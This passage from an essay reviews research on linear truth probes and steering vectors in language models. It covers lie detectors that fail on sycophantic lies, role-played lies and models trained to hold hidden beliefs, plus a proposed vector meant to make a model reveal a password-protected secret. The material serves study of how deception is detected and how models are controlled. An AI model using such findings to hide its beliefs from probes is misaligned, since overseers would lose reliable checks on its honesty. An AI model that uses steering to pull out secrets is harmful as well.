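Training on negations rules out one property that a probe might detect instead of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the consistency test in Burns and colleagues' method, which was meant to rule out such properties without any labels, can't do so. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and are never near a half, so the probe gets a perfect score whatever the correct answers are.

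The theorem doesn't show that such probes arise in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tried to produce them. They gave DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The unsupervised methods were good at identifying whether reviews were positive in the original texts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the extra words were added. Many of the probes trained with the method from Burns and colleagues instead perfectly separated the texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

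In a more realistic version, each text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This version counts less against Burns, because the post had said that a model probably wouldn't keep track of whether Bill Gates in particular would believe something unless the prompt brought this up. The random words are more damaging, because they have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs and still passed the consistency test.

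Neither experiment shows that the correct answer lacks a direction. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, they could see the sentiment of the reviews as well as the random words, though the random words were more prominent. The claim that few features other than truth pass the consistency test has failed, but the model could still represent both features linearly.

### The XOR argument

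The banana probes are also surprising because they detect an "exclusive or" (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. To pass the consistency test, a probe must give opposite answers for the "positive" and "negative" versions of the same text, so it must detect whether a particular word goes with a particular label, not just whether "Banana" is present. A disc's colour in Othello is the same kind of combination of ownership and turn. A linear probe can find an XOR only if the model represents it along its own direction.

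Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, claimed that if a language model represents two features linearly, it routinely represents their XOR linearly too, even if it has no obvious use for the XOR. Sam Marks thought this was "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments to refute it, but in January 2024 he reported that Shah was right.

Marks then argued that if this were true in general, probes should transfer very badly. If all the training statements are about geography, "true" and "true XOR not about geography" have the same value for every statement, so the probe picks up both. On statements about other topics, the two have opposite values. If they are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe does no better than chance. The formula is again g² − s², with s now the strength of the XOR. To avoid this, the training data would have to vary in every feature that the model represents, which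 is hardly possible.

Marks recognised that probes don't usually fail like this, and his own number probes had worked on Spanish words. In their replies, other researchers suggested that XORs are much weaker than ordinary features. That would explain why probes usually work, because the formula shows that a probe stays correct whenever s is smaller than g. One proposed reason for the weakness was that models compute each feature slightly differently when another is present. These differences are small but systematic, so a probe can detect an XOR that is only a side effect of them. Another was that XORs are less useful to the model than ordinary features, so less of its capacity goes to representing them.

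Marks was not fully satisfied, because the XORs of two features he had tested also seemed useless to the model. Any explanation based on usefulness had to account for why the model represented those but not the exponentially many XORs of three or more features.

The evidence for the general claim was also uneven. One researcher who tried to replicate it in another model found that probes were over 90% accurate for the two original features but at most 75% accurate for their XOR. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one of the features is present, which is wrong in only one of the four cases. The Othello network is also a likely counterexample. Linear probes for colour never worked well there, but they should have if the network represents whose turn it is along a direction and the XOR of two linearly represented features is always linearly represented.

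If every XOR were as strong as the features it combines, probes would fail on almost every new dataset, and they don't. But association is the XOR of truth and negation, and in early layers it is stronger than truth. Representing association also helps a model predict the next word, for example by linking a city to its country. Marks's argument is therefore useful in a narrower form, which is that a probe is at risk when its training data hold constant a feature whose XOR with truth helps the model make predictions.

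### Harder statements and different prompts

Probes can fail on more complex statements as well as negated ones. Poulis and colleagues tested them on progressively harder statements. Probes trained on simple city statements worked on combinations of two such statements, but not on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Probes trained on the same kind of statement with two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the five-city version itself.

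Poulis and colleagues take the 0.82 as a sign that the model can do the task, and so attribute the failure to the direction. But they did not check whether the model could answer the counting questions correctly. If it often miscounts, it may have no reliable judgement of truth for a simpler probe to find. The counting results are therefore weaker evidence against a common truth direction than the negation results, where the model clearly knows the facts.

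They also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the added text. At certain layers, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy when tested with it. Yet probes trained on arithmetic with such instructions transferred better to facts about cities. For probes trained on sums with two operations, transfer rose from weak to an average AUROC of 0.96. A prompt of the same length made of random words also moved the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer.

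A truth direction can therefore change before a conversation begins. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work by Stefan Schouten and others, who found that adding a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies it as true. In a conversation, each new message adds to the text before the next statement, so the outputs of a probe calibrated on isolated sentences could drift. Neither experiment tracked a probe from turn to turn, so the results don't show how quickly this happens or whether the changes accumulate.

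### Different kinds of truth and different kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on Llama-3.3-70B, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

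Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth did barely better than guessing on datasets of two other kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user would then expect false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies.

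In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Its training labels counted true statements as lies, so a probe that had learned anything about literal truth would get ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its scores gives an AUROC of about 0.72. The probe seems to have learned a mixture of literal truth and something specific to the pretence.

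The sycophancy result depends on what counts as a lie. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a professor may have deferred to an expert. If so, a truth probe would be right not to flag it. Consistent with this, the model switched more often when it was less confident in its first answer. But when Ying and colleagues restricted the data to confident first answers or to correct ones, the result hardly changed. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since experts can also talk people out of correct answers.

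Training a model for use as a chatbot seems to be part of why truth probes do poorly on sycophantic lying. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on such lies in the versions of Llama without this training, but 0.62 in the large chat model and 0.59 in a smaller one. Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, including both unusual kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset often fails to find it. Their result shows that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that the datasets have no direction in common. But the probe's training data included every kind of lie in the tests, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of lie. Ying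 and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe could be a blend of several narrower directions.

By the ordinary measure of angle, the probe directions for most pairs of datasets were nearly perpendicular, even when a probe trained on one dataset transferred almost perfectly to the other. Another measure, which gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one. (An R² of 1 would be perfect prediction.) Perpendicular probes therefore don't necessarily represent separate notions of truth. But the new measure explains less than it appears to, because it is mathematically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and two probes whose scores agree will naturally have similar accuracy.

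To look for narrower directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. Several successive perpendicular directions worked on every dataset. This alone doesn't show that the model has several general truth features, because some of the later directions may be remnants of the first. Marks and Tegmark discuss a theorem that removing the difference between the average true and average false activations is enough to stop any linear probe from telling true from false, but Ying and colleagues removed the directions found by logistic regression instead. More tellingly, they could still find directions after these removals that worked on one dataset and were close to useless on the others.

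Finally, they added the directions to a smaller Llama model while it answered factual questions. The narrow directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and Marks and Tegmark used a different task, in which the model judged a given statement. Still, these results offer no evidence that the model relies on the general direction when it recalls facts.

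Burns's original argument may help explain why context matters so much. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised the facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of what came next. Burns had described this mechanism in 2022. But if tracking truth helps a model predict what kind of text will follow, tracking the current speaker's reliability should help too, and an instruction to play a liar changes that reliability.

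### One direction, two directions or a spectrum

The prediction that truth probes transfer to new datasets has been partly confirmed. They transfer between very different subjects and even between fact and fiction, which few people would have assumed in 2022. But they fail on negated statements in early layers, on some tasks that require counting, and on lies that depend on what the user expects.

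The stronger claim, that models have one truth direction which a probe can find from any clear set of true and false statements, has failed. The early-layer results refute it as a claim about every layer, and the results on the two unusual kinds of lying refute it for the later layer that Ying and colleagues chose because its probes transferred best. These results don't refute the linear representation hypothesis itself, which doesn't require everything people call "truth" to be a single feature. Each narrower feature could still have its own direction.

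Burns's forecast of a small number of truth-like features is still undecided, because it was about models with superhuman knowledge, while these tests used models such as LLaMA-2 and Llama 3. Burns also never said how many features would be too many. The guess that current models have a single feature for what humans would say is true looks worse, since one such feature can't easily account for directions that work on only one kind of truth.

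Bürger's two-dimensional account is an accommodation, because it was developed to explain known failures on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had also described both parts of the account a year earlier. The account did imply that the same two directions should matter elsewhere in the model, which could be tested. This did not hold in general, because one direction dominates in early layers and the other in later ones.

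The spectrum account is also an after-the-fact explanation. Ying and colleagues proposed it to reconcile conflicting results, and almost any mixture of successful and failed transfer would fit it. It would be wrong only if no direction worked across all the datasets, or if no direction were specific to one of them. They reported tests of both possibilities in the paper that introduced the account.

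They also warned in February 2026 that new kinds of deception might evade even probes trained on varied data, and later studies found such failures. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Lie detectors based on activations worked on models that had only been prompted to lie, but did much worse on these 13. In September, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026, with Bürger as a co-author) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The warning was a registered prediction and it came true, but it was a safe one, because similar failures had been found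 for several years and a claim that something "may" happen is hard to prove wrong.

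## Forecasts that adding a vector would change behaviour

Adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs tests whether the network uses a direction more directly than a probe does. In early 2023, a small team led by Alex Turner wrote down predictions about whether such edits would work. Several included probabilities and some included dates, unlike the forecast about the Othello board that Nanda attributed to Olah.

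### A mouse in a maze

The team studied a network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a picture of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

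Team members recorded their predictions separately as they worked. Around the start of March 2023, before publishing any results, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) invited the public to make forecasts too. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, he said the aim was to guard against hindsight bias and promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

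Turner's first idea for editing the network came from earlier work on a "truth vector". He wondered whether there was a cheese vector too. To compute one, the team ran the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. They then subtracted the second activation from the first. In their two-number illustration, the activation is (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is

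(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Suppose the activation is (0, 0) when the mouse is on some other square. Subtracting the cheese vector changes it to (−1, −1), and the network calculates its next move from that new activation. The real vector had 32,768 numbers, and the team subtracted it about halfway through the network.

This has to work at the starting square, because (1, 3) − (1, 1) is (0, 2), the activation without cheese. But the team subtracted the same vector wherever the mouse was in the maze, and it isn't guaranteed to work at the other squares.

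The median probability of heading for the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, measured at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right split. The mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size made its moves incoherent, so the cheese vector was not just damaging the network.

Turner tried every available layer and kept the one with interesting results, but luck in that choice can hardly explain so large an effect over 100 mazes.

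In the public questionnaire, three readers gave probabilities of 70%, 66% and 50% that some edit to the activations could make the mouse get the cheese 90% less often without making it much worse at reaching the top-right corner. In the experiment, the median probability of a single step fell by 96%, which suggests that the answer is yes, although the team did not measure how often the mouse reached the cheese. The question also allowed almost any edit, so a "yes" is weak evidence about directions.

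### Why adding the vector did nothing

The team first thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse keener to find cheese, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also usually didn't work in another.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the vector instead affected whether the network detected cheese at one particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would do little because the network could already detect the cheese well. This implied that a vector from one maze should work in another with the cheese in the same place, and it did. It often worked even when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction.

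A toy layer with one number for each of four places shows how a linear representation could behave like this. Cheese in the first place gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and cheese in the third gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (1, 0, −1, 0), which still has the 1 for cheese in the first place. The real layer has a similar structure, with 128 grids of numbers called channels. The team found 11 channels in which the pattern moved with the cheese.

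On this account, "cheese here" and "cheese there" are separate features with separate directions. This explains the failed transfers after the fact, since nobody is known to have expected them. However, Grietzer's hypothesis led to a new test, which confirmed it. The only reason this does not count as a registered prediction is that the team reported the hypothesis and the result together, without dates. The hypothesis was also incomplete, since in some mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to slightly different behaviour.

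### Fourteen more networks and a second vector

The researchers who built the maze network had trained 15 versions, which differed in the size of the area where the cheese could appear. Turner avoided looking at results from the other 14 so that he could forecast them. He gave an 80% probability that the cheese vector would "visibly, obviously work" on at least seven.

The intervention worked on 13 versions, though one of these results was ambiguous because the mouse rarely went to the cheese anyway. In the remaining version, the cheese had always been on a single square during training and the mouse never went out of its way for it, so there was no cheese-seeking behaviour to test.

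This forecast left less room for later adjustment than any of the team's others, because it specified the method, the networks and the pass mark. Turner judged success by eye, but the margin was wide. The forecast counts as a registered prediction and was confirmed. But the team made it because the same method had just worked on a very similar network, and someone with no view about how networks represent concepts could have expected the same result.

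A teammate then objected that if such edits worked as generally as Turner believed, the maze network should have more than one useful vector. Turner agreed, and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He had already tried and failed in January. He gave his first new idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked.

He compared the activations for a maze with those for a version in which the open path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding the difference drew the mouse towards that corner, even in other mazes. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But subtracting the top-right vector did little, and adding too large a multiple of it made the mouse's moves incoherent.

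One reader suggested that the new vector changed what the network detected rather than its goal. Only one of the two mazes had a path to the corner, so adding the vector might make the network act as if there were a path where there was none. This mattered because Turner hoped to use such vectors to change the values of AI systems.

### Turner's conjecture and his changing odds

Turner called this hope the algebraic value-editing conjecture, according to which researchers could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining, using techniques about as simple as the cheese vector. For example, a researcher could record a language model's activations on a prompt that encourages nice answers and on one that doesn't. Subtracting the second set from the first would give a "niceness vector", which the researcher could add to the model's activations whenever it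 ran.

He also recorded the probability that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values:

| When | Probability | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the project | 60% | – |
| 4 March 2023 | 35% | Other vectors had failed in the maze network |
| 9 March 2023 | 65% | Further results, and related work he had learned about |

In 2024, Turner called the conjecture "my most successful prediction ever". He recalled seeing the implications for language models as soon as the cheese vector worked, and assigning the 60% then. His dated forecasts were only modestly successful. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If we count the event as having happened, Turner's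 three forecasts score 0.16, 0.42 and 0.12, so the first and last are better than a 50% forecast and the middle one is clearly worse. He also wrote at the time that he was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture.

### What readers expected from GPT-2

Turner also asked readers to forecast results on language models before he published any. He told them that the team had already done some preliminary work on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and asked them not to read anything into this. Three readers answered in full. The last column below is based on the results for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of the model, which the team published in May 2023.

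| Question | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will at least one vector work? | 85% | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Will the team report a "love" vector? | 80% | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| An "accepting death" vector? | 80% | 20% | 70% | Yes, roughly |
| A "speaking French" vector? | 85% | 80% | 95% | No |
| A "truth-telling" vector? | 50% | 10% | 25% | No |
| Will it be hard to avoid substantially harming the model's abilities? | 50% | 25% | 25% | No |
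| Can vectors be combined? | 70% | 80% | 60% | Sometimes |
| Do they work better in larger models? | 55% | 75% | 55% | Undecided |

The first question's criterion was easy to meet. One success was enough, however many vectors the team tried, and the team judged what counted as a success. Readers also had reason to expect a success, because they knew a publication was coming and researchers publish successes more often than failures.

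For the love vector, the team recorded the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate" just before layer 6 of the model's 48 layers. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the result by five and added it to the activations while the model processed "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult without the vector, but one continuation with it was "you're a wonderful person".

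Such examples make the method look somewhat better than it was. Turner disclosed that the team had chosen the post's opening example from 30 attempts and each later example from three.

A test with a "weddings" vector was less open to this kind of selection. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Adding the vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994, almost no change, on sentences about the shipping industry. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied perplexity by 0.890 for weddings and 1.132 for shipping. The vector was therefore at least as effective as the extra word, and it did less harm to predictions of unrelated text.

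The "accepting death" result, which the team listed as a success, is less clear-cut. The team subtracted the activations for "Want to stay alive" from those for "Want to die" and gave the model a passage about never wanting to die. The steered continuation called death a part of life, but then referred to accepting one's fate "as an immortal being".

Other vectors failed for no obvious reason. The vector from "Calm" to "Anger" made the model's text angrier, but the same pair in lower case had little effect, although the two vectors were similar in length. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" also worked poorly. When the team tried to make the model write a special phrase after the word "goose", it produced gibberish. They reported that combining two vectors "works sometimes". The hypothesis alone gives no reason to expect that whether anger has a usable direction would depend on capitalisation.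 Later studies found that steering vectors were often unreliable.

### The missing French vector

All three readers considered French the most likely of the four vectors named in the survey. It was the one the team failed to find, after trying for about an hour. Subtracting the activations for "My name is" from those for "Je m'appelle" gave a vector that made the model write, in English, about an animal called an "appelle".

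In the comments on the results, one reader described another way to make the vector, using sentences that began in English and switched to French partway through. At low strengths, the vector made GPT-2 switch in and out of French. At higher strengths, the model wrote text that looked French but made little sense, and eventually mostly repeated short words such as "le" and "en". The reader then found that GPT-2-XL didn't seem able to write sensible French even without steering, and moved on to a larger model that could.

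This is a plausible excuse for the hypothesis. A model might well have a direction for French that it could use to recognise the language, without being able to write it. Pushing the activation along that direction would then produce the model's best imitation of French, which is roughly what the reader saw. Turner and his team had also written that a vector could only activate abilities the network already had.

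The forecast still failed, because it was about whether the team would report a French vector. The explanation accounts for the failure after the fact, and no one has tested it. Someone could do so by, for example, checking whether the same method produces good French in a model that can write it.

French also has a large effect on the readers' scores. On the six questions with a reasonably clear answer, their average Brier scores were 0.22, 0.24 and 0.20, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Without French, the averages fall to 0.12, 0.16 and 0.06. Six questions are too few to rank the readers, but they show that the general forecast was much easier to get right than predicting which concepts would work.

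### A probe question without an answer

One question in the original maze questionnaire was closer to the hypothesis. Readers were asked for the probability that linear probes about halfway through the network could recover the cheese's horizontal and vertical coordinates with more than 70% accuracy. Most who answered said between 60% and 80%. One thought the network should represent the position somehow, but was unsure whether it would use coordinates for the whole maze or positions relative to the mouse.

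The channels that the team found suggest that a probe would succeed. In one of them, the value was about 0.6 at the cheese and usually about −0.2 elsewhere. Take a single row of four such numbers, with the cheese in column c. If a probe multiplies each number by its column number and adds the results, it gets

−0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 0.8 × c = 0.8c − 2.

This total is −1.2 for the first column, −0.4 for the second and so on, so it identifies the column exactly. The same method works for rows. In real channels, however, the background values vary, and a probe might pick up this variation as well.

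The network also uses these channels. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) redirected the mouse to chosen places by changing the channels' values. Changing all the cheese channels worked better than changing just one. But none of this is the accuracy score the questionnaire asked for. The team mentioned further work on linear probes, but no result for this question appears to have been published, so the verdict is undecided.

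### Whether the hypothesis produced the forecasts

Turner's surprise is good evidence that he had not derived his forecasts from the linear representation hypothesis. After the maze results, he asked, "Why doesn't algebraic value editing break all kinds of internal computations?!" He couldn't see why a highly non-linear network would still work when given activations unlike any it had produced in training. He also couldn't explain why the effects of two vectors roughly added up.

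The hypothesis suggests an answer to both questions. Additions along nearly perpendicular directions hardly disturb other features or each other. One reader made this connection in the comments, citing Olah's view of features as directions and Nanda's Othello results, but only after seeing that the vectors worked. (Turner's surprise was still partly justified, because the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that later layers will cope with unusually large values.)

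Reader 3 came closest to forecasting from the hypothesis. This reader speculated that networks learn linear representations and conditions for switching between them, and gave the highest probability that some vector would work in a language model. The idea also implied that a vector might work only at particular layers. But the reader offered it primarily to explain the maze results, which were already known, and only secondarily as a basis for forecasts.

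Turner was thinking of a different theory, shard theory, which he had helped develop. It holds that a trained network has several motivations that different situations trigger. If so, the network's activations would contain information about which motivation is active, and changing them could switch on another. Someone could therefore expect steering to work because of shard theory, or simply because it had worked in the maze.

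Turner based one forecast on the directions of vectors, and it was wrong. The wedding vector had 1,600 numbers at each position in the text, and he put a 75% chance on the vector not working if only some of them, such as the first 800, were added. He reasoned that cutting a vector in half should leave it pointing in a very different direction. To the team's surprise, the number of wedding-related words rose fairly smoothly with the share of the vector they added.

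Half of a vector's components preserve more of its direction than he assumed. If the two halves are equally large, the cosine of the angle between the full vector and either half is √½, so the angle is 45 degrees. A random vector in 1,600 dimensions would be almost perpendicular to the full vector. Adding half the components therefore still gives half the push along the original direction, so the hypothesis favours a partial effect. The results matched this imperfectly, because for five of the six prompts, wedding words appeared only when the team added at least 60% of the components, and for the sixth, adding 70% worked better than adding all of them.

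Forecasters registered a prediction that adding a vector could change a language model's output, and it was confirmed. This supports the hypothesis only modestly, because they mostly had other reasons for the prediction. Turner argued afterwards that "some kind of linearity must already be present" for such simple additions to work. That is a reasonable inference from the result, but it is not a prediction derived from the hypothesis.

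The full conjecture is undecided, because it never specified what would count as a deep change to a model's values. Making GPT-2-XL write about weddings changes the topic of its output, and the team acknowledged that the method might allow only "relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". By June 2023 they had renamed the method from algebraic value editing to activation addition. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) described it as a way to control a model's outputs.

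Turner had also described a sharper test, based on a suggestion by Tristan Hume. Researchers would instruct a capable model to keep a secret unless someone gave a password, and confirm that it complied. They would then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that made it reveal the secret in a range of situations. He gave a 65% probability that a competent team could find one within eight months.

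## Whether steering vectors transfer to new prompts and models

The "love" and "weddings" vectors changed what GPT-2-XL wrote, but one successful vector does not show that a behaviour has a single direction. If a behaviour does have one, the same vector should also work on new inputs for that behaviour, on prompts with changed instructions, and in other models, and researchers have tested all three.

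The linear representation hypothesis implies that steering vectors transfer to new inputs, because adding a feature's vector should strengthen that feature by the same amount whatever the input. It also implies that they transfer to new instructions, as long as the instructions do not change the feature's direction. Transfer to another model requires the further assumption that the two models arrange their features in similar ways.

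*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) calls a single direction that holds everywhere "a key prediction" of the hypothesis. It argues that success on familiar inputs is weak evidence for it, because almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region. The same paper reports the results, so transfer to new inputs and prompts counts as an implied expectation rather than a prediction made in advance.

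### New inputs for the same behaviour

Tan and colleagues tested 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Most datasets had 1,000 questions with two possible answers. One dataset measured whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later.

Contrastive activation addition finds a vector by attaching each of two answers to a question in turn, recording the activation at the answer's letter, subtracting one activation from the other, and averaging the differences over many questions. It extends the earlier "love" minus "hate" method from one pair of texts to hundreds. The measure of success was how much the vector raised the model's score for the desired answer relative to the other on separate questions.

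The vectors worked on average for many behaviours, but in several datasets almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. A vector that shifted the scores at random would do about as badly. (An input counts as moving the wrong way even if the shift is tiny, so the model's answer need not have changed.)

The same vector also often had a stronger effect when the desired answer had one label rather than the other, whether the labels were A and B or "Yes" and "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, which should have cancelled a simple preference for one letter out of the average. The choice of layer does not explain the failures either. When they searched all the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had used.

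Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The expectation that a vector works on new inputs holds well for some behaviours and fails for others.

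### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You are very interested in music." They put these in the user's message or the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. In the hardest cases, they computed a vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested the vector on user messages that discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse.

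Behaviours that steered well under the original prompts tended to steer well under the changed ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, where 1 would mean that the behaviours came in exactly the same order. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the effects, so it would still be 1 if every effect had halved. On average the effects were smaller under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

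Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts if the model already behaved similarly under both. This is a problem for using steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show. Vectors computed under two prompts also pointed in less similar directions the more the model's unsteered behaviour differed between those prompts, with rank correlations of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. Poulis and colleagues found that instructions similarly changed the truth directions they studied.

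The prediction that steering vectors transfer to changed prompts is therefore also partly confirmed. The changes in the vectors are the more troubling result for the hypothesis, because they suggest that the direction depends on the prompt. But each vector could also combine a direction shared by all the prompts with something specific to its own prompt.

### Why some behaviours steer more reliably

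In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finished in June 2025 and posted in February 2026, Joschka Braun looked for signs in the training data that a steering vector would work. Each pair of answers in that data gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The first sign is directional agreement, which is the mean cosine similarity between the individual differences and that average. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

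Suppose we have two datasets with three pairs each, and every difference has length 5. The datasets are identical except that the third difference is reversed in the second one.

| | Differences agree | Differences disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (4, 3), (4, −3), (5, 0) | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−5, 0) |
| Average (the steering vector) | (4.33, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine of each difference with the average | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, −1 |
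| Directional agreement | 0.87 | 0.2 |

Both averages point in the same direction, but the second is less than a quarter as long because the differences mostly cancel. Making it longer would not solve the problem, because for the third pair the vector points from the desired answer towards the undesired one, and a stronger push would move that input further the wrong way.

When all the differences have the same length, their directional agreement equals the length of their average, the steering vector, divided by the length of one difference. In Braun's data, individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable datasets they were more than four times as long, for an agreement below 0.25.

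The second sign is separability. To measure it, Braun projected the activations for desired and undesired answers onto the line through their two averages, then divided the gap between the averages by the typical spread within each group. A low value means the groups overlap, so position on the line only weakly indicates which answer the model has been given. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher separability were each associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way.

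Another of Braun's experiments suggests that a vector can steer unreliably even when the activation differences it averages agree closely. Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or five example answers. When the desired and undesired prompts differed only in the text before the question, their activation differences agreed so well that an average of ten pairs almost matched the full vector. But no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way. A likely reason is that every pair contained the same two contrasting instructions. Their wording would contribute the same difference each time, whether or not that difference was related to how the model chooses an answer.

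In the thesis, Braun also expected the results to hold for other language models and for other methods that add a constant vector, partly because of preliminary results on other models. This prediction remains undecided. The linear representation hypothesis makes it plausible, but the preliminary results were a more direct reason to expect it.

### Bad vectors or missing directions

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a direction exists and that averaging differences simply does not find it.

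Too little data is an unlikely cause. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. Some similarity is inevitable because the 150 pairs are among the 500, but completely random differences would give only about √(150/500), or 0.55. Most of the vectors had therefore stabilized well before the 250 pairs that Braun normally used.

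The data could still be misleading, in which case more of it would produce the same bad vector. Braun argued against this too, because the seven kinds of prompt gave quite different vectors that succeeded and failed on largely the same behaviours. Braun's conclusion that better training data could not fix the problem goes too far, since all seven kinds used the same underlying questions. If the questions for one behaviour measure several, all seven vectors for it will be worse. Braun and colleagues are more cautious in their shorter paper, where they allow that poorly chosen training data may be to blame.

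Tan and colleagues found that largely the same behaviours were steerable in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This does not show why some behaviours are hard to steer, because bad questions would make steering harder in both models, and so would the lack of a single direction for the behaviour in either model.

Some vectors for the same behaviour had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, which makes them almost perpendicular. Even this low similarity is compatible with a shared direction. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared direction and a part unrelated to the other vector. The cosine between the two vectors is then the product of their cosines with the shared direction. If each of those is 0.26, the product is 0.07. Both vectors could then steer through the same direction while consisting mostly of something else, which is the claim made in the defence.

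Braun also found that trained linear classifiers could separate the two kinds of answer even in datasets that steered badly. This is weak evidence that a good direction exists and the average misses it, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation had 4,096 numbers, and with so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

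Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether a better formula for the steering vector would help. They compared the average difference with a range of directions between it and one designed for probing. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each vector so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

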